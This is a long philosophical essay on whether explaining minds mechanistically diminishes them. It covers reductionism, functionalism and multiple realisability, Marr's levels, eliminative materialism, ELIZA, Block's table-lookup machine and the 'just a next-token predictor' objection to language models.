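# Can human minds be explained and reproduced without losing their significance?

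## What does it mean to explain a mind by its parts, and what might be lost?

Reductionism is the view that a thing's parts, their properties and their arrangement account for the thing and everything it does. Applied to the mind, it means that remembering, wanting and feeling pain can be explained by what brain cells do, or by simple operations that brain cells carry out. Thomas Hobbes expressed a similar view in 1651, when he called reasoning "nothing but reckoning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) lists this line among the precursors of modern theories of mind. Many people resist the idea, often because they fear that a mind explained this way would be a lesser thing, which has little to do with whether the explanation is correct.

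John Keats gave the complaint its best-known form in his 1819 poem "Lamia". In lines quoted by Read the Sequences' *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, Keats writes that "cold philosophy", which then included natural science, empties the air of its spirits and will "unweave a rainbow". The philosopher Daniel Dennett encountered the same complaint about consciousness. In *Explaining the “Magic” of Consciousness* (2003), Dennett wrote that people treat someone who explains a conjuring trick as a spoilsport, and someone who explains consciousness as something worse, a person who would turn us all into "mere protein robots, mere things".

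Even someone who favors explaining a mind by its parts can accept part of the worry that something is lost. Ernest Gellner, quoted in Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Reductionism*, held that a genuine explanation fits its object into a scheme of neutral, impersonal elements, and that explanation is therefore always "dehumanising". Whether anything of value is lost depends a good deal on what the reductionist is claiming.

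### Three claims under one name

The ontological claim is that everything consists of physical parts. On this view, an organism consists only of molecules and their interactions, so two organisms could not differ biologically without also differing chemically or physically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008), this is now the default position among philosophers and biologists.

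The theoretical claim is about laws, and Ernest Nagel gave the standard version in 1961. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains it, one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's, usually with the help of "bridge laws" that connect the two vocabularies. A bridge law might connect "temperature" with "average kinetic energy of the molecules".

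The explanatory claim is that the best explanation of what a thing does always runs through its parts.

A pendulum clock shows how one of these can hold without another. It consists of brass, steel and wood, and nobody thinks it contains anything else. Clockmakers know that lowering the weight on the pendulum slows the clock, and this rule follows from Newton's mechanics. One swing back and forth takes a time T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g the strength of gravity. If L grows by one per cent, each swing takes about half a per cent longer, and the clock loses roughly seven minutes a day. The bridge law here is that the clock's rate is its number of swings per day. So far the reductionist is right, both about what the clock is made of and about deriving the clockmakers' rule from mechanics.

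Now suppose that one Monday in spring the clock is exactly an hour slow. The reason is that the country put its clocks forward on Sunday and nobody in the house touched this one. A complete inventory of the wheels would show why the hands stand where they stand, and would turn up no fault. Nor would it carry over to the digital clock on the oven, which is an hour slow for the same reason and has no part in common with the first. A determined reductionist can reply that governments and householders consist of molecules too, so that a large enough physical story would contain the answer. It would, somewhere, but anyone reading that story would need the idea of a clock change to find it. (Had the clock been losing ten minutes a day, a worn wheel might well have been the best explanation. The trouble with the explanatory claim is the word "always".)

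Someone can therefore consistently accept the ontological claim and reject the explanatory one, and many people do. In *Reductionism in a historical science*, Rosenberg describes antireductionists in biology as agreeing that the physical and chemical facts fix all the others, but denying that molecular explanations must complete or replace the rest. Many self-described reductionists don't hold the strong form of the explanatory claim either. Shalizi defends reductionism and still thinks it silly to explain a football's bounce off a goalpost with Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. So a good part of the argument about minds is between people who agree about what minds are made of.

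### Functionalism and multiple realisability

The two slow clocks share no parts, but both are clocks because of what they do. According to functionalism, a mental state is likewise what it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to a mousetrap, since one might say that anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap. On a deliberately simple functionalist account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong, the desire for it to stop and, unless a stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning.

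For functionalists, a mental state's role includes its connections to other mental states. This separates functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Someone who believes it will rain may take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, or leave it at home if she enjoys singing in the rain. A functionalist therefore has to consider what happens between the stimulus and the response.

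If the role is what matters, different materials or mechanisms might fill it. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used it against the theory that pain is a certain physical and chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find a state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. The defender must then do the same for every other psychological state. A single counterexample would refute the theory. If a hungry octopus and a hungry dog are in physically different states, for example, hunger is not a type of brain state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists, but he treated this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Evolution had produced nearly the same eye in octopuses and mammals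 from different kinds of cells, and it might also have produced the same physical state for pain in both.

The idea that different physical structures can support the same mental capacity still looks reasonable, though less secure than it once did. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, notes that memory depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. Many philosophers have concluded from cases like this that psychology cannot be reduced to neuroscience. But some of the best-known examples now look weaker. When experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, the animals could see to some extent. Sceptics point out that they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets and that the rewired tissue had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual tissue, so it is doubtful that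 this was different machinery doing the same job. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also caution that evidence that several materials can do a job is not evidence that any material can, which matters for claims about minds in silicon.

Functionalism doesn't require minds to be physical. Putnam remarked that a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could have the right functional organisation. Most functionalists are materialists because they also think that only physical things are likely to fill the functional roles.

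### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an influential account of how to explain something that can run on different machinery in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a 1982 book. Marr at first believed that the truth about the brain was "basically neural". His early theory held that each of the 15 million Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, a region involved in movement, could learn more than 200 patterns. The theory disappointed him because, even if it was correct, it did not explain how to program a mechanical arm. He came to see the same problem with the "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. Finding such a cell would show that it exists, but not why the brain has it or how anyone could build one.

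An account of the task was missing. Marr proposed that understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, and he illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds. It adds, rather than multiplying, because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a basket should leave the price alone. The order in which the goods reach the cashier shouldn't matter. Splitting the shopping into two piles and paying for each should come to the same total, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. In Marr's account these conditions settle that the operation has to be addition. (Multiplication fails at once: a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero.)

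The next level down is the procedure, which involves a way of representing the numbers and a set of steps for working on them. The register might use ordinary decimal digits, starting from the right and carrying when a column exceeds nine. It might instead use binary, where thirty-seven is 100101. Roman numerals can also represent thirty-seven, as XXXVII, but they make arithmetic much harder, so the choice of representation affects which steps are practical.

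The bottom level is the physical material, such as the cogs in an old cash register or the transistors in a newer one. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register, though the two have nothing physical in common. Marr's more extravagant example was an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, and some facts about the mind belong mainly to one of them. The eye's physical mechanisms explain the afterimage that follows a look at a light bulb. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a transparent box that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation for the flipping must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that never mentioned that the drawing fits two solid shapes equally well. Marr compared studying perception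 through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

This is strong evidence against the explanatory claim, and it comes from a scientist who had no quarrel with the ontological one.

### Explaining, predicting, imitating and reproducing

Explaining a mind is different from predicting it, reproducing its behavior or copying its parts, and much confusion comes from mistaking success at one of these for success at another. The same distinctions apply to a cash register. A regular customer might learn what a usual basket costs and predict the next bill without knowing that the machine adds. An engineer might build a device that gives the same totals by a different procedure. An apprentice might copy the original cog by cog and end up with a working register, but still be unable to say why it carries digits.

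Prediction needs only a reliable pattern. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts the weather without producing it. The difference becomes clear when someone intervenes, since moving the needle to "fair" will not stop the rain. Researchers now train AI models on records of human behaviour and use them to predict choices outside those records. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) acknowledges that such predictions, however accurate, do not explain the processes behind the choices. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that the models may also succeed by exploiting accidental correlations in the data. They can still help researchers explain behaviour, because when a model predicts it well and the best available theory predicts it badly, the theory has missed some pattern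 in it.

Imitation means producing the same outward behaviour by any means. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), most current AI systems match human performance in some respects through mechanisms unlike human ones. The paper calls such systems "functionalist", a looser use of the word than the one above. A philosophical functionalist would ask whether the system's internal states play the same roles as human mental states do, and matching outputs do not show this.

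Reproducing a mind requires more than explaining it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal processes, so that it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". A model that matches the outputs without necessarily running the same processes is a simulation. For emulation, the processes must match at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A model could copy every connection between neurons but leave out their chemistry. Whether it reproduced the mind or only part of the brain's structure would depend on which details the mind requires.

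Explanation differs from imitation and reproduction because it produces an understanding in someone's mind. Astronomers, for example, can explain an eclipse without making one. Keats's complaint was about explanation, whereas the fear that people will matter less once machines can do what people do is about imitation and reproduction. That fear would arise even if nobody understood how the machines worked.

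### What might be lost

Four things seem to be at risk. The first is the existence of mental things. Reducing them to brain processes can mean identifying the two or, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminating the mental altogether. The writer Robert Wright, whom Dennett quotes, suspected that Dennett's theory amounted to the claim that consciousness "does not exist". The second is felt experience, what it is like to taste coffee or to be in pain, which a complete account of the brain's functions might leave out (David Chalmers calls this the hard problem). The third is the standing of reasons and persons, since a belief that results from the motion of molecules may seem not worth considering, and a head full of small mechanisms may seem to have nobody in charge of it. The fourth is worth. People might come to merit less care or admiration once their minds turn out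 to be mechanisms that others can explain or copy, even if their value in themselves stayed the same.

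## When does explaining something show that it was never there?

Science has shown that some things people believed in never existed. German miners used to blame a goblin, the kobold, for ore that looked valuable but yielded no silver and gave off poisonous fumes. The ore contained arsenic and cobalt, a metal named after the goblin, and miners no longer believe in kobolds. In "Lamia", Keats complains that philosophy will empty the "gnomed mine" as well as unweave the rainbow. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the essay on Read the Sequences, replies that these are different cases, because science showed that there were no gnomes in the mine, whereas the rainbow still exists after being explained.

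### Socks and mirages

Yudkowsky tells the cases apart by asking why people hold the belief. Someone believes that she is wearing socks because light bounces off the socks into her eyes and nerve impulses travel to her visual cortex. The socks are among the causes of her belief, so science has explained the belief without explaining it away. A traveller in a desert believes that he sees a lake because hot air near the ground has bent light from the sky up towards his eyes, and he takes the patch of blue for water. That explanation is complete without a lake, so science has explained his belief away.

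Explaining a rainbow shows what it is made of. Raindrops bend and reflect sunlight, and red light comes back most strongly at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun. People were looking at that arrangement of light and water when they first talked about rainbows, so the rainbow was there all along. The miners' story, however, can be explained by arsenic, bad air and a good deal of folklore, without there ever having been a goblin.

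Why would anyone confuse the two? Yudkowsky suggests that when physicists say there are no *fundamental* rainbows, some listeners hear that there are no rainbows. Nobody can model a Boeing 747 quark by quark, so engineers use a description that includes wings and airflow, even if the basic laws of physics mention neither. Someone who forgets that these are two descriptions of one aeroplane may think that the physicist has denied the wings. The word "mere" encourages the mistake. To call a belief the mere result of moving molecules suggests that molecules have replaced the reasons for it. (Whether reductionism undermines belief in itself in this way is a matter for later.)

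The test has limits that are easy to miss in Yudkowsky's examples. When a traveller sees a mirage, the sight is no evidence of a lake, but the desert may still have one. Ruling out the gnomes also required noticing that nothing else in the mine had to be explained by them. The test also works only for things that could have caused our beliefs about them. Tomorrow's sunrise hasn't caused anyone's belief in it, but that is no reason to doubt that the sun will rise.

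### Heat, phlogiston and vital force

People believed in heat because fires warmed them and hot pans burned their fingers. The molecules in a hot pan move faster than those in a cold one, and they pass some of that motion on to the skin. Molecular motion had been burning people's fingers all along, so heat still exists in this explanation, described as molecular motion. Physicists did give up caloric, a weightless fluid that many eighteenth-century chemists had taken heat to be. Count Rumford reported in 1798 that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on, which is hard to explain if the metal contained a fixed amount of fluid.

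Explaining how things burn showed that phlogiston didn't exist. Chemists had supposed that burning things gave off this substance, which explained why a log leaves only a little ash and why a candle under a jar goes out (the air could hold no more phlogiston). But metals get heavier when they burn. Antoine Lavoisier argued that a burning substance takes in a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. The true explanation of why people believed in phlogiston involves real burning, with flames, escaping smoke and oxygen, but no substance that leaves every burning thing.

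Vital force was supposed to be the extra ingredient that made matter alive. People had good reason to suspect something of the kind, because living things grow, heal and reproduce, and nobody could see how ordinary chemistry would manage it. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without a kidney. That alone did not end belief in vital force, but as biologists worked out how cells use food and copy themselves, there was less and less left for it to explain. Nobody concluded that plants and animals are not alive, though anyone who had defined life as the possession of vital force would have had to.

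In each case people kept the thing they had been pointing at and dropped a theory about it. Philosophers of mind were slow to distinguish explaining a thing from showing that it doesn't exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Richard Rorty suggested in 1965 both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas answered in 1972 that these claims are incompatible, since a sensation that is identical with a brain process exists as surely as the brain process does. The entry also reports that in 1974 Steven Savitt introduced the terms "ontologically conservative" for theory changes that reduce the old things to new ones and "ontologically radical" for those that eliminate them. In these terms, the change in the theory of heat was conservative and the abandonment of phlogiston was radical.

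### When the old description is half right

Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 and called it "dephlogisticated air". Oxygen caused his belief, but we could say either that he was wrong about the nature of a real gas or that he believed in something that doesn't exist. Which is right depends on how much of his description the gas has to fit. The same is true of atoms. The word means "uncuttable", but physicists kept it after they learned to split atoms, because atoms still had nearly all the other properties chemists had attributed to them.

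The self is a harder case of this kind. Suppose a woman believes that she has one. The causes of her belief include a body, a store of memories, a brain that keeps track of both, and a habit of saying "I". If by a self she means these things, she has one. If she means a single unchanging owner of all her experiences, she may not have one. David Hume looked for such an owner in 1739 and could not find it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him as arguably an eliminativist about the self. It treats Baron d'Holbach as an eliminativist about free will, because he denied that anything in human psychology matches the common notion of freedom. Many philosophers reply that the common notion doesn't require as much as he thought.

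Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether selves exist. Their disagreement can matter. If someone's hope of surviving death rests on the unchanging owner, she loses the basis for that hope when she stops believing in the owner, whether or not she still calls her body and memories a self.

### Are there beliefs and desires?

Eliminativism is the view that some ordinary mental concepts refer to nothing and should be dropped. Its best-known defence is *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, by the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981). Churchland thinks that beliefs and desires may well turn out not to exist, just as phlogiston did.

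The argument starts from the claim that everyday talk about beliefs and desires is a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology, and a theory can be false even if it is familiar. Folk psychology has laws, though people rarely state them. For example, someone who fears that it will rain wants it not to rain. If someone wants the window shut, believes that turning the handle will shut it, and is able to turn the handle, she will turn it unless she has a conflicting desire or a better method. Churchland compares these laws with those of physics. Physics uses phrases such as "has a mass of *n* kilograms", where *n* stands for a number, and folk psychology uses phrases such as "believes that *p*", where *p* stands for a sentence. Both use relations between these numbers or sentences to predict what will happen.

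Churchland concedes that people predict one another remarkably well, but he lists many subjects that folk psychology barely explains, including sleep, mental illness, the speed of memory and the ability to catch a ball on the run. He considers learning the most serious problem. Folk psychology describes learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but a baby has to learn how to form and handle beliefs in the first place, and that learning can't consist of handling beliefs. He adds that the theory has hardly improved since Sophocles and is now applied to fewer things than when people explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy. It also isn't connected to chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, which fit together. Churchland thinks folk psychology now looks much as alchemy must have looked when chemistry was taking shape.

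On this view, introspection can't settle the matter, because a person who notices a belief in herself is already using folk psychology to interpret whatever is going on in her head. Similarly, people were once completely certain that they saw the heavens turn around the earth every day. Still, the conclusion is only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

The main reply comes from functionalism. If a belief is whatever plays a certain causal role, then discoveries about neurons can't show that beliefs don't exist, just as discoveries about steel can't show that mousetraps don't exist. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by saying that a spirit called mercury inhabited them. Faced with modern chemistry, an alchemist could say that being "ensouled by mercury" was always a functional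 state, the state of tending to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other matter in the same state. Nothing in chemistry would then refute him. The same defence would rescue phlogiston, and because it can save any theory, however bad, it gives no reason to trust the theory that people have beliefs.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the word "functional" settles the question, because something still has to fill the role. But beliefs have a better claim than the alchemists' spirits, and Churchland's own account of alchemy helps to show why. He says alchemists owed their success with metals to craft knowledge, not to their theory. Our success in predicting people does depend on a theory, which is that they have beliefs and intentions. If a woman writes to an acquaintance abroad that she will be under the station clock at noon in three weeks, he can predict where her body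 will be to within a few metres, without knowing anything about her brain. It is hard to see how such predictions could succeed so often if nothing in her head carried information about the station and steered her towards it.

Churchland could point out that Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with circles that do not exist, so a theory's predictive success does not prove that the things it describes are real. Still, Churchland's list of folk psychology's failures is partly unfair, because it includes things folk psychology never tried to explain, such as how the eye judges depth.

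Another reply holds that folk psychology sets a standard of rationality, which facts about neurons could not refute. Churchland responds that the link between believing some premises and believing what follows from them is no more a standard than the link between a gas's pressure and its temperature. People happen to value many of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not others, such as people being shattered when they learn that something they set their hearts on will not happen.

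It seems most likely that brains contain states that do much of what people say beliefs do, but that these states are less tidy and less like sentences than the word "belief" suggests. Philosophers would then have to decide, as physicists did with atoms, whether to revise the concept or abandon it. Tümkaya, in a recent dispute with the philosopher William Ramsey over what eliminativism entails, reads it mainly as advice to rebuild concepts as science succeeds. This reading is much less alarming than the claim that nobody has ever believed anything.

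### ELIZA, and "I could have written that"

Intelligence adds a difficulty that heat doesn't, because people often find a clever machine less clever once they understand how it works, whereas a physicist who understands a stove doesn't find it any colder.

Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) opens *ELIZA*, his paper on the conversation program of that name, with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away." He says it fits no field better than computer programming, especially artificial intelligence. Programs dazzle even experienced observers until someone explains the workings in plain language. The observer then sees a collection of procedures, each easy to follow, thinks "I could have written that," and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reconsider ELIZA in this way, and thought few programs needed it more.

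ELIZA's user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program scanned the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty. The highest-ranked keyword in the sentence determined the reply. For example, "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". A reply based on "I" would be dull, such as "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher, on the theory that people who say it usually have someone in mind, so the program could reply "Who in particular are you thinking of".

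Each keyword came with templates for cutting up the sentence and rules for building a new one. One template matched "you", then any number of words, then "me". Applied to "It seems that you hate me", it produced four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule discarded the first piece and put the third into a stock frame, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would have treated "It seems that you blorple me" the same way. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program made an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. One user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and much later typed only "Bullies". ELIZA then printed a question about whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there.

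The question is effective only because of what the user reads into it. Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist for this reason. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking, not that the therapist knows nothing about boats. The illusion could be so strong that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

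ELIZA's users felt understood because of its keywords and templates and their own generous assumptions. This explanation includes nothing that understood them, so in this case it does explain the understanding away. The observer's "I could have written that" is a different complaint, that the procedures are comprehensible. If this were enough to disqualify a mechanism, no mind could remain intelligent once somebody understood it. ELIZA has no claim to understanding because it holds no information about boyfriends, bullies or boats, which would be just as true if the program were too complicated for anyone to follow.

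Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had noticed the observer's part in this almost twenty years earlier. In a 1948 report, quoted in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014), he called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that people who can explain and predict its behaviour feel little temptation to see intelligence in it. In a 1952 radio discussion he applied the point to brains as well, saying that anyone who could see cause and effect working themselves out in one would think it "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

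This could mean that intelligence depends only on the observer, in which case a good enough explanation would abolish it. But Turing also said that the object's own properties count, and Proudfoot reads him differently, comparing intelligence with colour. Many philosophers hold that a thing is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, yet people can still be wrong about what is red. A tomato looks grey under a yellow street lamp but is still red. If the comparison holds, an engineer who has just read the code may be badly placed to judge a machine's intelligence, just as someone under the lamp is badly placed to judge the tomato's colour. At the least, the engineer's disappointment reflects a change in the engineer, since the machine works as it did before anyone examined it.

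### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the strongest reason to reject the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says, however those replies are produced. Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, is often read as defining intelligence this way.

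Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party makes only sensible remarks, and store the list in a machine. To keep those remarks consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. The judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for an hour. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though Aunt Bertha would do no better in the conversation.

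If Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun while looking at exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. If we apply the test with the socks and explain why the judge believes there is a mind behind the replies, the explanation does include a mind, but it is the programmer's. The machine is therefore less like a mirage of water, as ELIZA was, than like a television picture of a real lake somewhere else.

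The obvious objection is size. Block takes an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts what a judge could type in one turn of at most 500 characters, using mostly common words, and gets more than 10³⁶⁷ possibilities. Fifty such turns give about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ possibilities. The paper prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

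Stuart Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation a machine could sustain with a given amount of storage. Speech at 200 words a minute, with five bits of information in each word, carries about 16.7 bits a second. The machine must therefore prepare for roughly 2^(16.7*t*) different conversations of *t* seconds, and each extra second multiplies that number by about 100,000. Shieber then imagines a memory nearly seven billion light years in radius, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit so small that a proton would hold more than 10⁵⁰ of them. This impossible device could keep up for 37 seconds, and making it ten times wider would add six tenths of a second. A memory one mile in radius, with a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre, would last for less than six seconds. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*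 (2015), Shieber's short account of the result, notes that the argument assumes only the laws of physics.

Block had foreseen the objection. He replied that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every possible case, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He also suggests that matter elsewhere might be infinitely divisible, with creatures the size of electrons to do the recording. Both men can be right, because they are answering different questions. Block shows that "intelligent" does not mean able to converse sensibly, while Shieber shows that nothing in this universe could converse sensibly for a few minutes by looking up complete conversations.

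### What would a mechanism need?

Block says that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, though he wishes he could say more about it. He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours, because it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they turned out to reason by quite different methods. He suggests that the richness may have to do with general principles for learning and solving problems.

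In McDermott's example, the judge says early in a conversation that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio, each with its own copy of everything that might follow. Any sensible programmer would store the name in one place and fetch it when needed, which would reduce all those branches to one. McDermott doesn't allow such devices to anyone who claims that a trivial program could pass the test, because a programmer who used enough of them would be doing research in artificial intelligence rather than filling in a table.

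One difference is that an intelligent mechanism stores a thing once and uses it in many situations, including ones nobody prepared it for. But reuse can't be the whole difference, because ELIZA was tiny and its template for "you" and "me" worked on endless sentences that Weizenbaum had never seen. ELIZA reused a pattern of words, with no information about anything the words described. A mechanism with a good claim to intelligence would have to reuse information about its subject and combine pieces of it to reach something new. Mechanisms can do this to different degrees, which is one reason to distrust any argument that concludes a machine is simply intelligent or not.

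Block has a case that challenges this answer too. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and so predicts what that person would type. It needs no gigantic table, and it can go on for years. Block thinks it still isn't intelligent, because it is only computing the paths of particles. A functionalist will question the word "only". The calculation might contain states related to one another just as the person's thoughts are, and in that case the person could equally be described as only particles following paths.

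McDermott defends even the table. Suppose scientists had a program that correctly models a human mind, and other software automatically converted it into an equivalent table, as programmers sometimes store a calculation's results to speed it up. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. The example shows that a table need not be a record of a programmer's intelligence, but it is less clear that the conversion preserves everything important. In the original program, one stored fact, such as the judge's name, helps to produce thousands of different answers. Nothing in the table does this, because each answer is stored on its own branch and would stay the same if all the others changed.

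### "Just a next-token predictor"

The current version of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Developers first train these models on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Critics often conclude that a model is *just* a next-token predictor. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this argument "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They object to critics who say "just" without identifying the capacity that the model supposedly lacks. They distinguish Justaism from criticism that names a specific failing, and from developed arguments that handling the form of language is not the same as grasping its meaning.

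They answer the next-token version with an analogy. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers". The analogy shows that a simple training goal doesn't imply a simple system. A model that has to predict what people write might do better if it represented what those people were trying to achieve. Hussain and colleagues add that developers now usually train models further, with human ratings and with rewards for correct answers, so it is often false that a model has learned only to predict text.

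The other version is that the thing is just a machine. If "cognition" means something only humans can have, this is true by definition and uninformative. A milder form is that we need very strong evidence before accepting that a machine has cognition, because people credited even ELIZA with thought. Hussain and colleagues accept this warning but also warn that people have long thought themselves exceptional, as the study of animal minds has shown.

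The analogy with evolution rebuts an argument against machine cognition but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't provide one in favour. Simple goals often do produce simple systems. A program that only counts which word most often follows each word is also a next-token predictor, and nobody thinks it understands anything. In Marr's terms, "next-token predictor" describes a system's task but leaves its procedure open. Weizenbaum's readers had been shown the procedure, but someone who knows only what a model was trained to do has not.

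The calculations about Block's machine show that language models don't produce their replies by looking up complete conversations. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers of sixteen bits each holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's formula, an exhaustive table of that size would cover about two and a half seconds of talk, but language models hold conversations that last for hours. They may still rely on memorised fragments. Hussain and colleagues reasonably ask critics who say so to show how much a model depends on memory and why this should count against it, given that people rely on memory too.

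They recommend concentrating on what can be observed, using clear and consistent tests of ability. Block's machine shows why good scores alone can't settle the matter, though the more varied and unpredictable the questions are, the fewer shortcuts could produce the answers. An investigator can also examine a model more directly than Turing's judge could, by altering a stored fact inside it and checking whether only one answer changes or every answer that should depend on that fact.

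## How does a functional explanation of a mental ability work, and what does it reveal?

Taking ELIZA apart showed that nothing in it understood anything. No single neuron understands anything either, but people do, so operations that lack understanding must somehow produce it together. A functional explanation divides an ability into simpler operations and shows how they combine to produce it.

### Dividing an ability

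A functional explanation starts by saying exactly what the ability is, which is Marr's top level of analysis. "Memory" is too vague to explain, but holding a seven-digit phone number in mind for ten seconds is specific enough that anyone can check whether a person has done it.

The next step is to propose simpler operations that would do the job together. Perhaps one part of the system holds sounds for a couple of seconds before they fade, and another restores them by silently repeating them. Each of these operations must then be divided further. Silent repetition, for instance, needs one operation that steps through the digits in order and another that prepares each sound. The dividing stops when every remaining operation is simple enough for a few cells or switches to carry out.

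If silently repeating a number keeps it in memory, people who have to mutter "the, the, the" while they wait should remember less. Long words should also be harder to hold in mind than short ones, because they take longer to say. Psychologists have found both effects. If storing and repeating are separate operations in the brain, injuries should sometimes impair only one of them. Neurologists have described some patients who have trouble only with storing and others who have trouble only with repeating.

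In *Functional Analysis*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1975) compares explaining an ability in terms of simpler ones to explaining how an assembly line makes a product. The line's ability to make the product comes from the workers' simpler abilities and the order in which they use them. Similarly, someone who can't cook can bake a cake by following a recipe if none of its steps requires special skill. Some abilities can be explained without this kind of analysis. A cork rises through water because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and a general law explains this without reference to the cork's parts. Cummins thinks an analysis is more interesting when there is a wider gap between what the whole can do and what its parts can do, because more of the explanation then depends on how the parts are organised. Analysing the noise of the circulation is therefore uninteresting, since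 the heart and vessels each make a noise and together make more of it. It is much more interesting to explain how a system whose parts store ones and zeros can solve logic problems.

A functional analysis explains what a system can do without explaining how the system came to have its parts. For example, the heart's pumping explains why blood circulates, but not why vertebrates have hearts.

### The little person in the head

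Suppose someone explains vision by saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where something looks at it. That viewer must also be able to see, and explaining its sight the same way would require a second viewer inside the first. Philosophers call this inner viewer a homunculus, or little person, and critics have long suspected that theories of the mind can't avoid relying on one.

Dennett's answer was to allow little people as long as each is stupider than the one it helps to explain. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes a passage from 1978 in which a programmer divides the task of understanding English questions among evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divides each of those among less clever assistants. The assistants at the bottom can only pick the larger of two numbers when told to, so a machine can replace them. The regress ends there because no cleverness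 is left to explain. By the same reasoning, an explanation is bad if its flow chart has a box marked "work out what the question means" that nobody has divided further, because it still relies on a little person who understands the question.

Some people want to keep an inner person in the explanation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett quotes, said that if a community of computers lives in his head, "there had also better be somebody who is in charge". Dennett replies that a theory of consciousness that still contains that somebody hasn't begun to explain consciousness. Dennett may be right about explanation without having settled what becomes of the person.

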